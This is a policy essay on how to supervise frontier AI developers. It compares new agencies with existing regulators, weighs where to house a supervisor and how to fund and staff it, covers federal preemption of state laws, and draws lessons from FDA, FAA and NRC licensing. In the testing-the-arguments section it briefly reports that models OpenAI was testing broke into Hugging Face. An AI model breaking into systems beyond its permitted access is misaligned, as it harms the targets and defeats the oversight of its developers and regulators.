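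The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023, a short outline rather than a bill, suited frontier models better. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models (its example was GPT-4) would register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To keep the licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. Both senators' earlier doubts had influenced the text, which called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff and would have let people sue AI companies for certain harms. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Microsoft welcomed many of the framework's principles but wanted it to cover AI's opportunities more fully.

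The British government had already chosen the other route. Its white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, rejected a new AI regulator on the grounds that one would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing bodies. Instead, regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority would apply five principles within their own fields:

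- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

The principles had no legal force of their own. The government expected to eventually give regulators a statutory duty to consider them, but in February 2024 it was still deciding whether to do so. Meanwhile, a team inside government would monitor risks across the economy and look for gaps between regulators.

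In its white paper, the government thought it premature to regulate foundation models specifically, but within a year it was less sure. In its February 2024 consultation response, it acknowledged that highly capable general-purpose models challenged an approach organised by use, because one model could affect many sectors and no regulator was responsible for the model itself.

### Testing the arguments

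A sectoral regulator usually encounters AI only when somebody uses it in that sector. Hirono raised this problem with IBM's Montgomery, noting that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. IBM answered that rules on uses apply whatever the technology, so they will still work when the technology changes. That is a good answer for loans and job applications, but it does not cover what happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. No customer was using the models, and no sectoral regulator was supervising the test. Rules on uses would also do little to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. The supervisor of frontier models therefore needs authority over the developer itself, although Congress could give that authority to an existing agency.

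Marcus's argument about expertise is also persuasive, at least for frontier models. Few people can judge whether a developer has tested properly for dangerous capabilities, and AI companies pay them much more than governments do. If a dozen agencies each try to hire them, most will end up with one or two. Smith replied that every agency would need AI specialists anyway, for example to help the FDA judge AI used in drug trials or the Federal Aviation Administration judge AI used in aircraft design. But those specialists need different skills. Someone who examines mortgage software needs to understand lending and discrimination, not how to measure whether a model can help build a biological weapon. It makes sense to put the people who can test for dangerous capabilities in one place.

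Blumenthal told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them." The same warning applies to existing regulators.

Montgomery's strongest objection to a new agency was delay, but giving an existing agency a new job also takes time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later with functions taken from several existing agencies. In October 1998, Congress asked the FTC to protect children's privacy online. The FTC already had offices, lawyers and investigators, but its rule did not take effect until April 2000. Two examples can't settle the matter, and the bureau took more than a year to write most of its rules. Still, the examples suggest that using an existing agency saves less time than it seems to. An existing agency's real advantage is that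 it can use its current powers while it prepares for the new job. A statute could keep that advantage by letting one collect reports from developers until the new agency is ready.

Altman's worry about speed was that an agency might slow American companies down and help China. But this risk depends on how demanding the rules are, and would apply equally if the FTC enforced them.

An agency that covers all AI could duplicate existing rules, which is a serious problem. The hearing touched on whether existing agencies were sufficient, and American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks* noted that the answer would affect the compliance burden on banks that use AI to make lending decisions. Those banks must already explain why they refuse loans, and a general AI agency might ask them to explain the same software again in a different form. Booker thought several agencies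 could regulate the same technology, and gave cars as an example. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates emissions, NHTSA regulates safety, and another agency regulates commercial lorries. This works because each has a fairly clear subject. If a new AI agency covered only the training and release of frontier models, most banks would never have to deal with it.

Relying on several existing regulators can also let companies choose the one they prefer. In 2007 Countrywide, a large US mortgage lender, changed its legal status to move from its previous regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. A frontier developer couldn't switch so easily, but it might describe the same model as a consumer product to one agency and as a research project to another.

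Capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch. Hawley said at the hearing that this usually happens, and Marcus warned of rules that do little except keep small competitors out. A dedicated AI agency would be especially exposed because it would deal every day with a handful of rich companies that know more than it does. In an exchange at the hearing that illustrates the problem, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman replied "I love my current job" and offered to recommend other people.

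Older agencies can be captured too. Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore oil companies and policed their safety. The Interior Department broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Altman also saw an advantage in having few companies at the frontier, since a regulator would have fewer to watch closely. Hawley concluded from the history of capture that people who had been harmed should be able to sue AI companies. Marcus did not rule out lawsuits but pointed out that they could take a decade or more. Congress could allow lawsuits whichever agency it chose, so the risk of capture is a weak reason to prefer either a new agency or an existing one.

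Giving a single agency all the authority over frontier models is also risky, because a weak director or a budget cut could leave nobody in charge. In February 2025 the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told its staff to stop nearly all their work. Spreading authority over several agencies should reduce this risk, because all of them would have to fail together. But in 2025 the EEOC, the CFPB and the SEC all withdrew guidance or proposals within months of each other, under the same President. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents have had even more control over commissions such as the EEOC and the SEC.

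State regulators and private lawsuits offer better protection against a single point of failure because the President does not control them. Someone worried about that risk should therefore focus less on the number of federal agencies than on whether the federal law would displace state laws.

### Two ways to combine them

Google's hub and the UK's central team are both advisory. They can publish common tests, warn regulators about new dangers, and keep agencies from each writing their own definition of AI. This costs little, requires hardly any new law, and helps most where regulators already have strong powers. The FDA, for instance, could use a better test for medical software immediately because it can already refuse to approve a device. But neither body can give an agency jurisdiction that the legislature has withheld. A hub could recommend that a developer test a general-purpose model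 before releasing it, but neither the hub nor most of the agencies it advises could require the test.

Microsoft's version gives the central body its own powers over models and leaves their uses to existing regulators. Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and another company builds it into software that reads X-rays. The central body would check that the developer had tested the model for dangerous capabilities and secured its weights. The FDA would check whether the software read X-rays accurately. If the FDA traced a fault in the software to the model, it would need a way to tell the central body, which might then find the same fault in products the FDA doesn't review. The statute should therefore require the two to share information and specify which acts first.

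The boundary is harder to draw when one company both trains models and sells applications, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the same failure might be a problem with the model, the application or both. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most uses. But where one company develops both the model and a system based on it, the AI Office can supervise that system as well. Montgomery told the Senate in 2023 that the EU's approach was "very consistent" with regulating uses. The law the EU later adopted does regulate many uses, but it also has separate duties and a separate supervisor for models.

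For frontier models in the United States, this second combination has the strongest case. It closes the gap before release, brings scarce testers together, and leaves the FDA and the bank regulators to do what they already do well. This leaves open whether the central body should be a separate agency or an office inside a department.

### How positions had changed by late 2026

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership, according to the *Washington Post*. On 9 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Mandatory rules do not have to include a licence or a new agency, so this may not have been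 a return to Altman's 2023 proposal. A national law could also benefit OpenAI if it preempted the separate requirements of California, New York and Illinois.

Google and OpenAI signed the White House accord that September, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. Microsoft and IBM did not sign. The accord is voluntary and creates neither the network of sectoral regulators that Google had called for nor the licensing agency that OpenAI had called for. Marcus has been more consistent, and argued again for an AI agency in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*.

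Proposals in Congress have moved towards a new regulator inside an existing department. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for an independent body in 2023, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would run compulsory tests through the Energy Department. The three later proposals would all use the Commerce Department. Using an existing department avoids some of the work of building an agency from nothing while still giving someone specific responsibility for frontier models.

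In Britain, the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to place requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill to do this by September 2026, and its AI update of 7 September did not list one. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but relies on developers for access. A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which the 2023 white paper had rejected.

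## Placing, funding and staffing the supervisor

A supervisor dedicated to frontier models could be a separate agency or an office inside an existing department. Bills from 2025 and 2026 would put it in at least four places in the federal government, and New York and the European Union have made their own choices. Each place has its own staff and equipment, and most have another job that may conflict with supervision.

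### Where lawmakers have put it

The Commerce Department is the most popular choice to house the supervisor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Commerce already employs the government's main civilian testers of AI models, but it also promotes American business and decides which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, influenced his decisions in a case of suspected chip smuggling. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the inquiry finds, similar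 questions will arise about any official who both supervises AI companies and promotes their sales.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would use the Department of Homeland Security instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the department would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The department already contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals and power companies defend their networks. That work prepares it to deal with a model that breaks into computers, but not to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. CISA also has opponents in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objections to the agency have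 helped hold up the long-term renewal of a law on sharing information about cyber threats. A supervisor in the same department could face similar opposition.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department to run the compulsory tests in their 2025 bill. The department runs national laboratories with supercomputers, nuclear weapons scientists and secure buildings for classified work, so it could safely test whether a model can provide dangerous information about weapons design. But the laboratories also use AI companies' models in their own research, so the department would supervise its suppliers.

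Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would split supervision between two agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would review models before release. The NSA has staff with security clearances, but outsiders would find it hard to judge any reviews it conducted in secret.

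Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that their bills would pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Developers would therefore want it to open quickly. But a President could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or the Senate could do so by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

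New York put its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners are used to inspecting company records, but their job has never included testing models for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission directorate that also promotes Europe's digital industry.

The table compares these bodies with two that test models but cannot compel developers: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A dash means no specific figure is available.

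| Supervisor | Legal form | Who appoints the head | Budget | Staff | Mandatory powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for AI Security (FRONTIER Act) | New office in Commerce | Commerce Secretary | No sum authorised; fees for registration only | No provision | Write rules, license verifiers, demand extra assessments |
| Homeland Security (AI Kill Switch Act) | Existing department | President, with Senate consent | – | – | Write rules, receive incident reports, order shutdowns |
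| Energy (Hawley-Blumenthal bill) | Programme in an existing department | President, with Senate consent | – | – | Test models before release |
| Department of AI (Sanders-Casar bills) | New cabinet department | President, with Senate consent | – | Pause lasts until fully staffed | Write and enforce safety rules |
| New York's office | Part of the state's financial regulator | Governor, with state Senate consent | – | – | Register developers, receive incident reports, write rules |
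| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | European Commission | €46.5 million at launch | More than 125 in 2025 | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict them, impose fines |
| CAISI | Centre in Commerce without a founding statute | Commerce Secretary | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | – | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | UK government | About £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None |

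Britain's institute has had much more money than CAISI, but it can't make a developer cooperate. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would have that power but little money.

### CAISI and the FRONTIER Act's new office

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A Commerce Secretary could therefore close it without a change in the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with it voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In 2026 it lost two senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul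 Christiano.

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have made CAISI the supervisor of frontier developers. It would have written CAISI into law, authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

Seven weeks later the FRONTIER Act gave the job to a new Under Secretary and left out all of this support. Critics say this would create an important office with too few resources to do its work, and they are right on the main points. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates the post in a single definition, which says that the Commerce Secretary shall appoint the Under Secretary. The bill has no section establishing the office, sets no qualifications for the post, authorises no money, grants no special hiring powers and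 does not mention CAISI. The only fee it lets the Under Secretary charge must match the cost of registering large developers, so the fee could not pay for anything else.

Within 180 days of enactment, the new office would have to produce:

- minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish
- rules for licensing and overseeing independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess the largest developers
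- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties
- a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents
- a second confidential channel for large developers' reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally

The first three are full rulemakings with public comment. The FTC took about 18 months on its children's privacy rule, so expecting an office with no staff to finish three rules in six months seems unrealistic.

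The Under Secretary must also review every report that a developer submits through the two channels. Large developers would normally send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The very largest would also need an IVO assessment at least every six months and would have to respond to each one. With five such developers, the office would receive about 20 summaries, at least 10 assessments and at least 10 responses a year, and it would need staff who could understand them.

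Some of the bill would work even if the office were late. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework a year after enactment whether or not the Under Secretary had written any rules. Incident reporting would depend on the office, because developers must send reports through its own channel. Independent verification would depend on it even more. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity for the work, so the duty would never begin if no such IVO were licensed.

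In the bill's defence, an authorisation only permits spending. Congress must still appropriate the money, so the missing $100 million was never guaranteed, and CAISI has operated for years without an authorisation. The sponsors also divided their June draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. But even if Congress passed both that bill and the FRONTIER Act, the FRONTIER Act would not put CAISI's testers under the new Under Secretary. Congress could fix this with a short section that moved CAISI into the new office and authorised a budget for it.

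The method of appointment is harder to decide. Commerce's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. Letting the Secretary choose could fill the post months sooner, which matters with a 180-day deadline, but senators would lose the chance to question candidates publicly about their ties to AI companies.

The office would also have less authority than its list of duties suggests. The Secretary would decide whether to halt a model, without needing the Under Secretary's agreement. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers, but could not lower them to cover dangerous models from smaller training runs.

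A designer who can't guarantee the supervisor's budget should decide who bears the consequences if the supervisor falls behind. Under the Sanders-Casar bills, developers would have to wait. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed review team would let models through before finishing its tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would go without independent verification for longer.

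### Paying for it with fees or appropriations

US agencies mostly depend on annual appropriations, which let elected representatives check whether an agency is spending well. But a supervisor can lose its staff because of a budget dispute unrelated to its work. Companies that have failed to get a weaker law can also lobby for a smaller budget for the supervisor.

Fees are a steadier source of funding. New York's Department of Financial Services and federal bank supervisors charge the industries they supervise. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not a bill, for a National AI Charter Authority funded by the fees companies pay for permission to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

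Frontier developers could easily afford to fund the supervisor. To count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. If five such companies split the June draft's $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or about 0.6 per cent of that minimum.

A supervisor can come to depend on the companies that pay it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which attracted Countrywide before the financial crisis, was funded by charges to the lenders it oversaw. One of them, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue and collapsed in 2008. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would pay a larger share of an AI supervisor's revenue. But if there were a single federal supervisor, a developer could not take its fees elsewhere, as Countrywide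 could. The statute should also set the charge by a formula based on the previous year's spending, so that the supervisor would not immediately lose income by restricting a model.

Fees alone can't fund a new supervisor at the start, since someone must first write the rules for collecting them. The most practical arrangement is to fund it by appropriation for the first two or three years, then by fees that cover the full cost of supervision.

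### Technical pay and capture

The main federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress has allowed the SEC and the federal bank regulators to use their own, higher scales. Britain's AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance to civil service pay and has advertised senior posts at up to about £145,000. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that a government doesn't have to match company salaries, although it probably has to pay much more than usual.

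Borrowing specialists is faster than hiring them. A Republican bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would let CISA try this with people from national laboratories, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. People on loan from laboratories and universities pose fewer problems than those from AI companies, who may return to an employer whose models they have just examined.

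The FRONTIER Act reduces the need for government experts by relying on independent verification organisations (IVOs). Gottheimer thinks that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. IVOs also risk being captured by developers, because each developer would choose and pay the IVO that assessed it. Before 2008, banks similarly chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities.

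The bill has some sensible protections. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose it if that changed. It would send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for changes after reading the final report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

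Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework, the bill holds the Under Secretary's own staff only to the ethics rules that cover all federal employees. Long bans on joining AI companies after leaving government may deter the specialists the office needs, since those who test frontier models have few other employers. A narrower rule could let former officials work for a developer but bar them from dealing with the supervisor on its behalf for two years.

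Companies can also influence a supervisor's design before it exists. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would place supervision in the Commerce Department and require companies like Anthropic to test their models, submit to outside evaluation and report major incidents. But Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend one. These limits may be reasonable, but legislators should remember that the company proposing them would be subject to the law.

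### Whether federal law should displace state supervisors

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the most disputed part of these bills. It could override the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call cited, the draft would have blocked a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

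The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It covers transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate companies that merely use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of laws the clause targets. The bill itself is less clear, because it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether a duty California imposed in January 2026 is new.

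The sponsors want to avoid what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The case against a patchwork is stronger for frontier models than for most AI products. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and testing it slightly differently for each of several states may add cost without adding much safety.

Opponents say that states are the only governments supervising frontier developers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great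 American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act's timing makes this worse. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply from enactment, while most federal duties would begin a year later and independent verification later still. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted states to keep their laws until the federal replacements were ready. Congress should delay preemption until then, even if it wants a single national standard. Otherwise developers might face neither state nor federal supervision while the Under Secretary was still hiring staff.

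States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive reports and sue for civil penalties, so some of the enforcers would be officials the President doesn't control. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would suspend the state's case. Opting in also depends on procedures that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline, so an understaffed office might leave the states waiting.

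On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would preempt weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, creating what she called a federal floor. California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. Both the July bill and the new version would replace California's deadline with the shorter federal one, but only the new version would let a state require reports within 24 hours.

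Deadlines are easy to compare, but many other rules are not. One state might require fewer audits than federal law but make developers publish every audit in full, and lawyers could argue for years about which rule was more protective. A floor bill should specify who decides, perhaps the Under Secretary with an appeal to the courts. A floor would also give companies less of the uniformity they want, because they would still have to follow stricter state laws.

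Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill, which would set a floor. Another bipartisan group published an outline on the same day as Trahan (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but with 56 Senate seats they would normally need at least four Republican votes to pass a bill, as well as President Trump's signature.

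### What the White House can compel

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC might have a deception case if a company dismissed its auditor but kept telling customers it had one. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would avoid even this risk.

The Super Intelligence Force can't compel developers either. Congress did not create it, so it has no power of its own to demand documents, impose fines or require tests. It can coordinate officials who have legal powers, such as Andrew Ferguson at the FTC. That may be enough to make a company cooperate, especially one already under investigation, but that depends on which officials are in the group and how much the President cares.

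Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licences or preclearance. The FRONTIER Act would limit the White House further by making the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

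## Choosing a model to copy: the FDA, FAA, NRC or FCC

Wherever Congress puts the supervisor, it must also decide what a developer has to show before going ahead with a model. Most proposals borrow the answer from an agency that already decides which dangerous products people may sell or use. The FDA approves medicines and medical devices. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls the radio spectrum and the devices that use it.

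Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's basic method "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Companies test more thoroughly when the regulator can refuse the product, and the regulator needs the test results to make an informed decision.

### The FDA: staged trials before sale

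Before a drug company tests a drug on people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trials. The FDA has 30 days to object. The trials then grow in stages, so few people will have taken the drug if it does serious harm early on. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI and society, describes three stages. The first usually has fewer than 100 participants, lasts several months and looks for a safe dose. The second has up to several hundred patients and can last two years. The third has up to 3,000 volunteers and runs for one to four years.

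The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. FDA scientists examine the trial data, may inspect the company's records and factories, and sometimes consult an outside committee. The review normally takes about a year for a new drug, or eight months if the FDA gives it priority. The application fee was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, while the Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that a multi-stage trial costs tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can easily afford.

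The burden of proof is on the company throughout, so the FDA can keep a drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. A former FDA chief counsel told the institute that this gives companies a reason to educate the agency about their technology.

The FDA measures benefits and side effects in a defined group of patients with a particular condition. The institute illustrates this with hypothetical software that guides a robotic arm to draw blood. Its maker tests it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, aiming to prove 98 per cent accuracy, and an examiner can check the result by counting the misses. No similar trial could cover everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

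Even good trials can miss a serious danger. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after trials, most of them fairly short, on several thousand people. In 2000 a larger trial by its maker, Merck, found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller. Merck suggested that the older drug had protected the heart, and the label carried no warning about the result until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

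The FDA can demand new warnings, order further studies and withdraw its approval. But its ability to act drops significantly once a product is on sale, according to *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, a memo from the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do more research.

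Unlike a drug's molecule, an AI model may change every few weeks after approval. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical software by approving planned changes in advance, though a new use still needs its own approval. A supervisor could likewise approve a frontier developer's routine updates in advance, but require the developer to return for approval before, say, letting its model control other people's computers.

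Another FDA shortcut is riskier to copy. The FDA clears many devices because they resemble one already on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of "predicate creep", in which each device differs a little from the last until the newest is very different from anything the FDA originally examined. Frontier developers release new models so often that the same could happen with AI models within a year or two.

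The FDA also has resources that no AI supervisor is likely to have soon. In 2023 its budget was about $8 billion, roughly half of it from industry fees, and it employed around 18,000 people. It concentrates these resources on the riskiest products, and only about 2 per cent of the software that counts as a medical device falls into its highest risk class.

### The FAA: certifying the design, the factory and each aircraft

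An aircraft manufacturer needs three kinds of approval. For a type certificate, it must show that the design meets the FAA's safety standards. It first agrees with the agency on which standards apply and how it will use analysis, ground tests and flight tests to prove compliance. For a production certificate, it must show that its factory can reproduce the design reliably. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly.

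The FAA requires engineers to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause it. Certifying a new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years, and certifying a modified one takes three to five. The FAA generally doesn't charge US manufacturers for this, but their own tests can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

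Copies of a model are exact, so a developer has no manufacturing process to certify. The closest equivalent to the airworthiness certificate would be a check that customers are using the version the developer tested, with the same safeguards switched on.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so the law lets it authorise manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

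The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail. In 2012 Boeing applied to certify it as a modification of the 737, a design from the 1960s. The MAX included new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing first described MCAS as moving part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but did not properly update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

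Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In September 2020 a House committee concluded that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell the agency about important safety concerns. Congress responded that December by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it.

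An AI supervisor may want to delegate work to a model's developer, which employs most of the people who understand the model. The FAA requires approval for design changes and can order every operator to fix a fault it discovers later. MCAS was still approved, because the people who decided what needed a fresh review lacked important information. The same thing could easily happen with AI, since developers often test an early version of a model and then train it further. A rule that copied the FAA's approach would need to specify which changes make an earlier test result invalid.

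### The NRC: two licences and inspectors at the plant

Traditionally, a company needs a permit from the NRC to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for a single combined licence instead. A reactor manufacturer can have its design certified separately, so that later applicants don't have to argue about it again. The applicant must show that the plant could survive specified accidents, and must estimate how often the core might be damaged. The NRC's guideline is less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

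The NRC is a more useful precedent than the FDA for anyone worried that a frontier model could be stolen or misused before release, because the NRC's construction permit would correspond to a development licence. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug a company abandons, by contrast, is usually harmless.

The NRC's licensing can be slow and expensive. NuScale, an American company, applied in December 2016 for certification of a small reactor. It said that preparing the application had taken more than two million hours of work and cost more than $500 million. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, but the certification didn't become final until January 2023. By then NuScale had redesigned the reactor to produce about 50 per cent more power, which required another application. The NRC approved the new version in May 2025, but NuScale and its customers had already cancelled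 the first planned plant in 2023 as costs rose.

Higher interest rates and steel prices also hurt that project, so the NRC was not the only cause. But six years is far too long for a frontier model, since OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-5 in only slightly more time. The NRC also bills applicants a little over $300 an hour, so a slow review costs them more. Congress lowered the rate for companies developing advanced reactors in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors.

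Once a plant is running, the NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors there. They can go where they like and talk to anyone, much as federal examiners can inside the largest banks. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years, which reduces the chance that they grow too close to its managers.

Inspectors on site can still miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner. Signs of the acid leak had been visible for years. Inspectors at an AI company would have a harder job, because nobody has comparable experience recognizing early warnings in AI.

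The NRC's rule on plant changes may be the part of its system most useful for regulating AI. A plant's owner can make a change without asking the NRC if it first checks the change against a list of criteria, such as whether it would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident. The owner must keep a record of each evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. A change that fails the check needs an amendment to the licence. A similar rule would let a frontier developer correct a fault immediately but require it to get permission for a change that improved the model's ability to break into networks. The difficulty is that the developer would make the first judgement, as Boeing did with MCAS.

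### The FCC: spectrum licences and private certifiers

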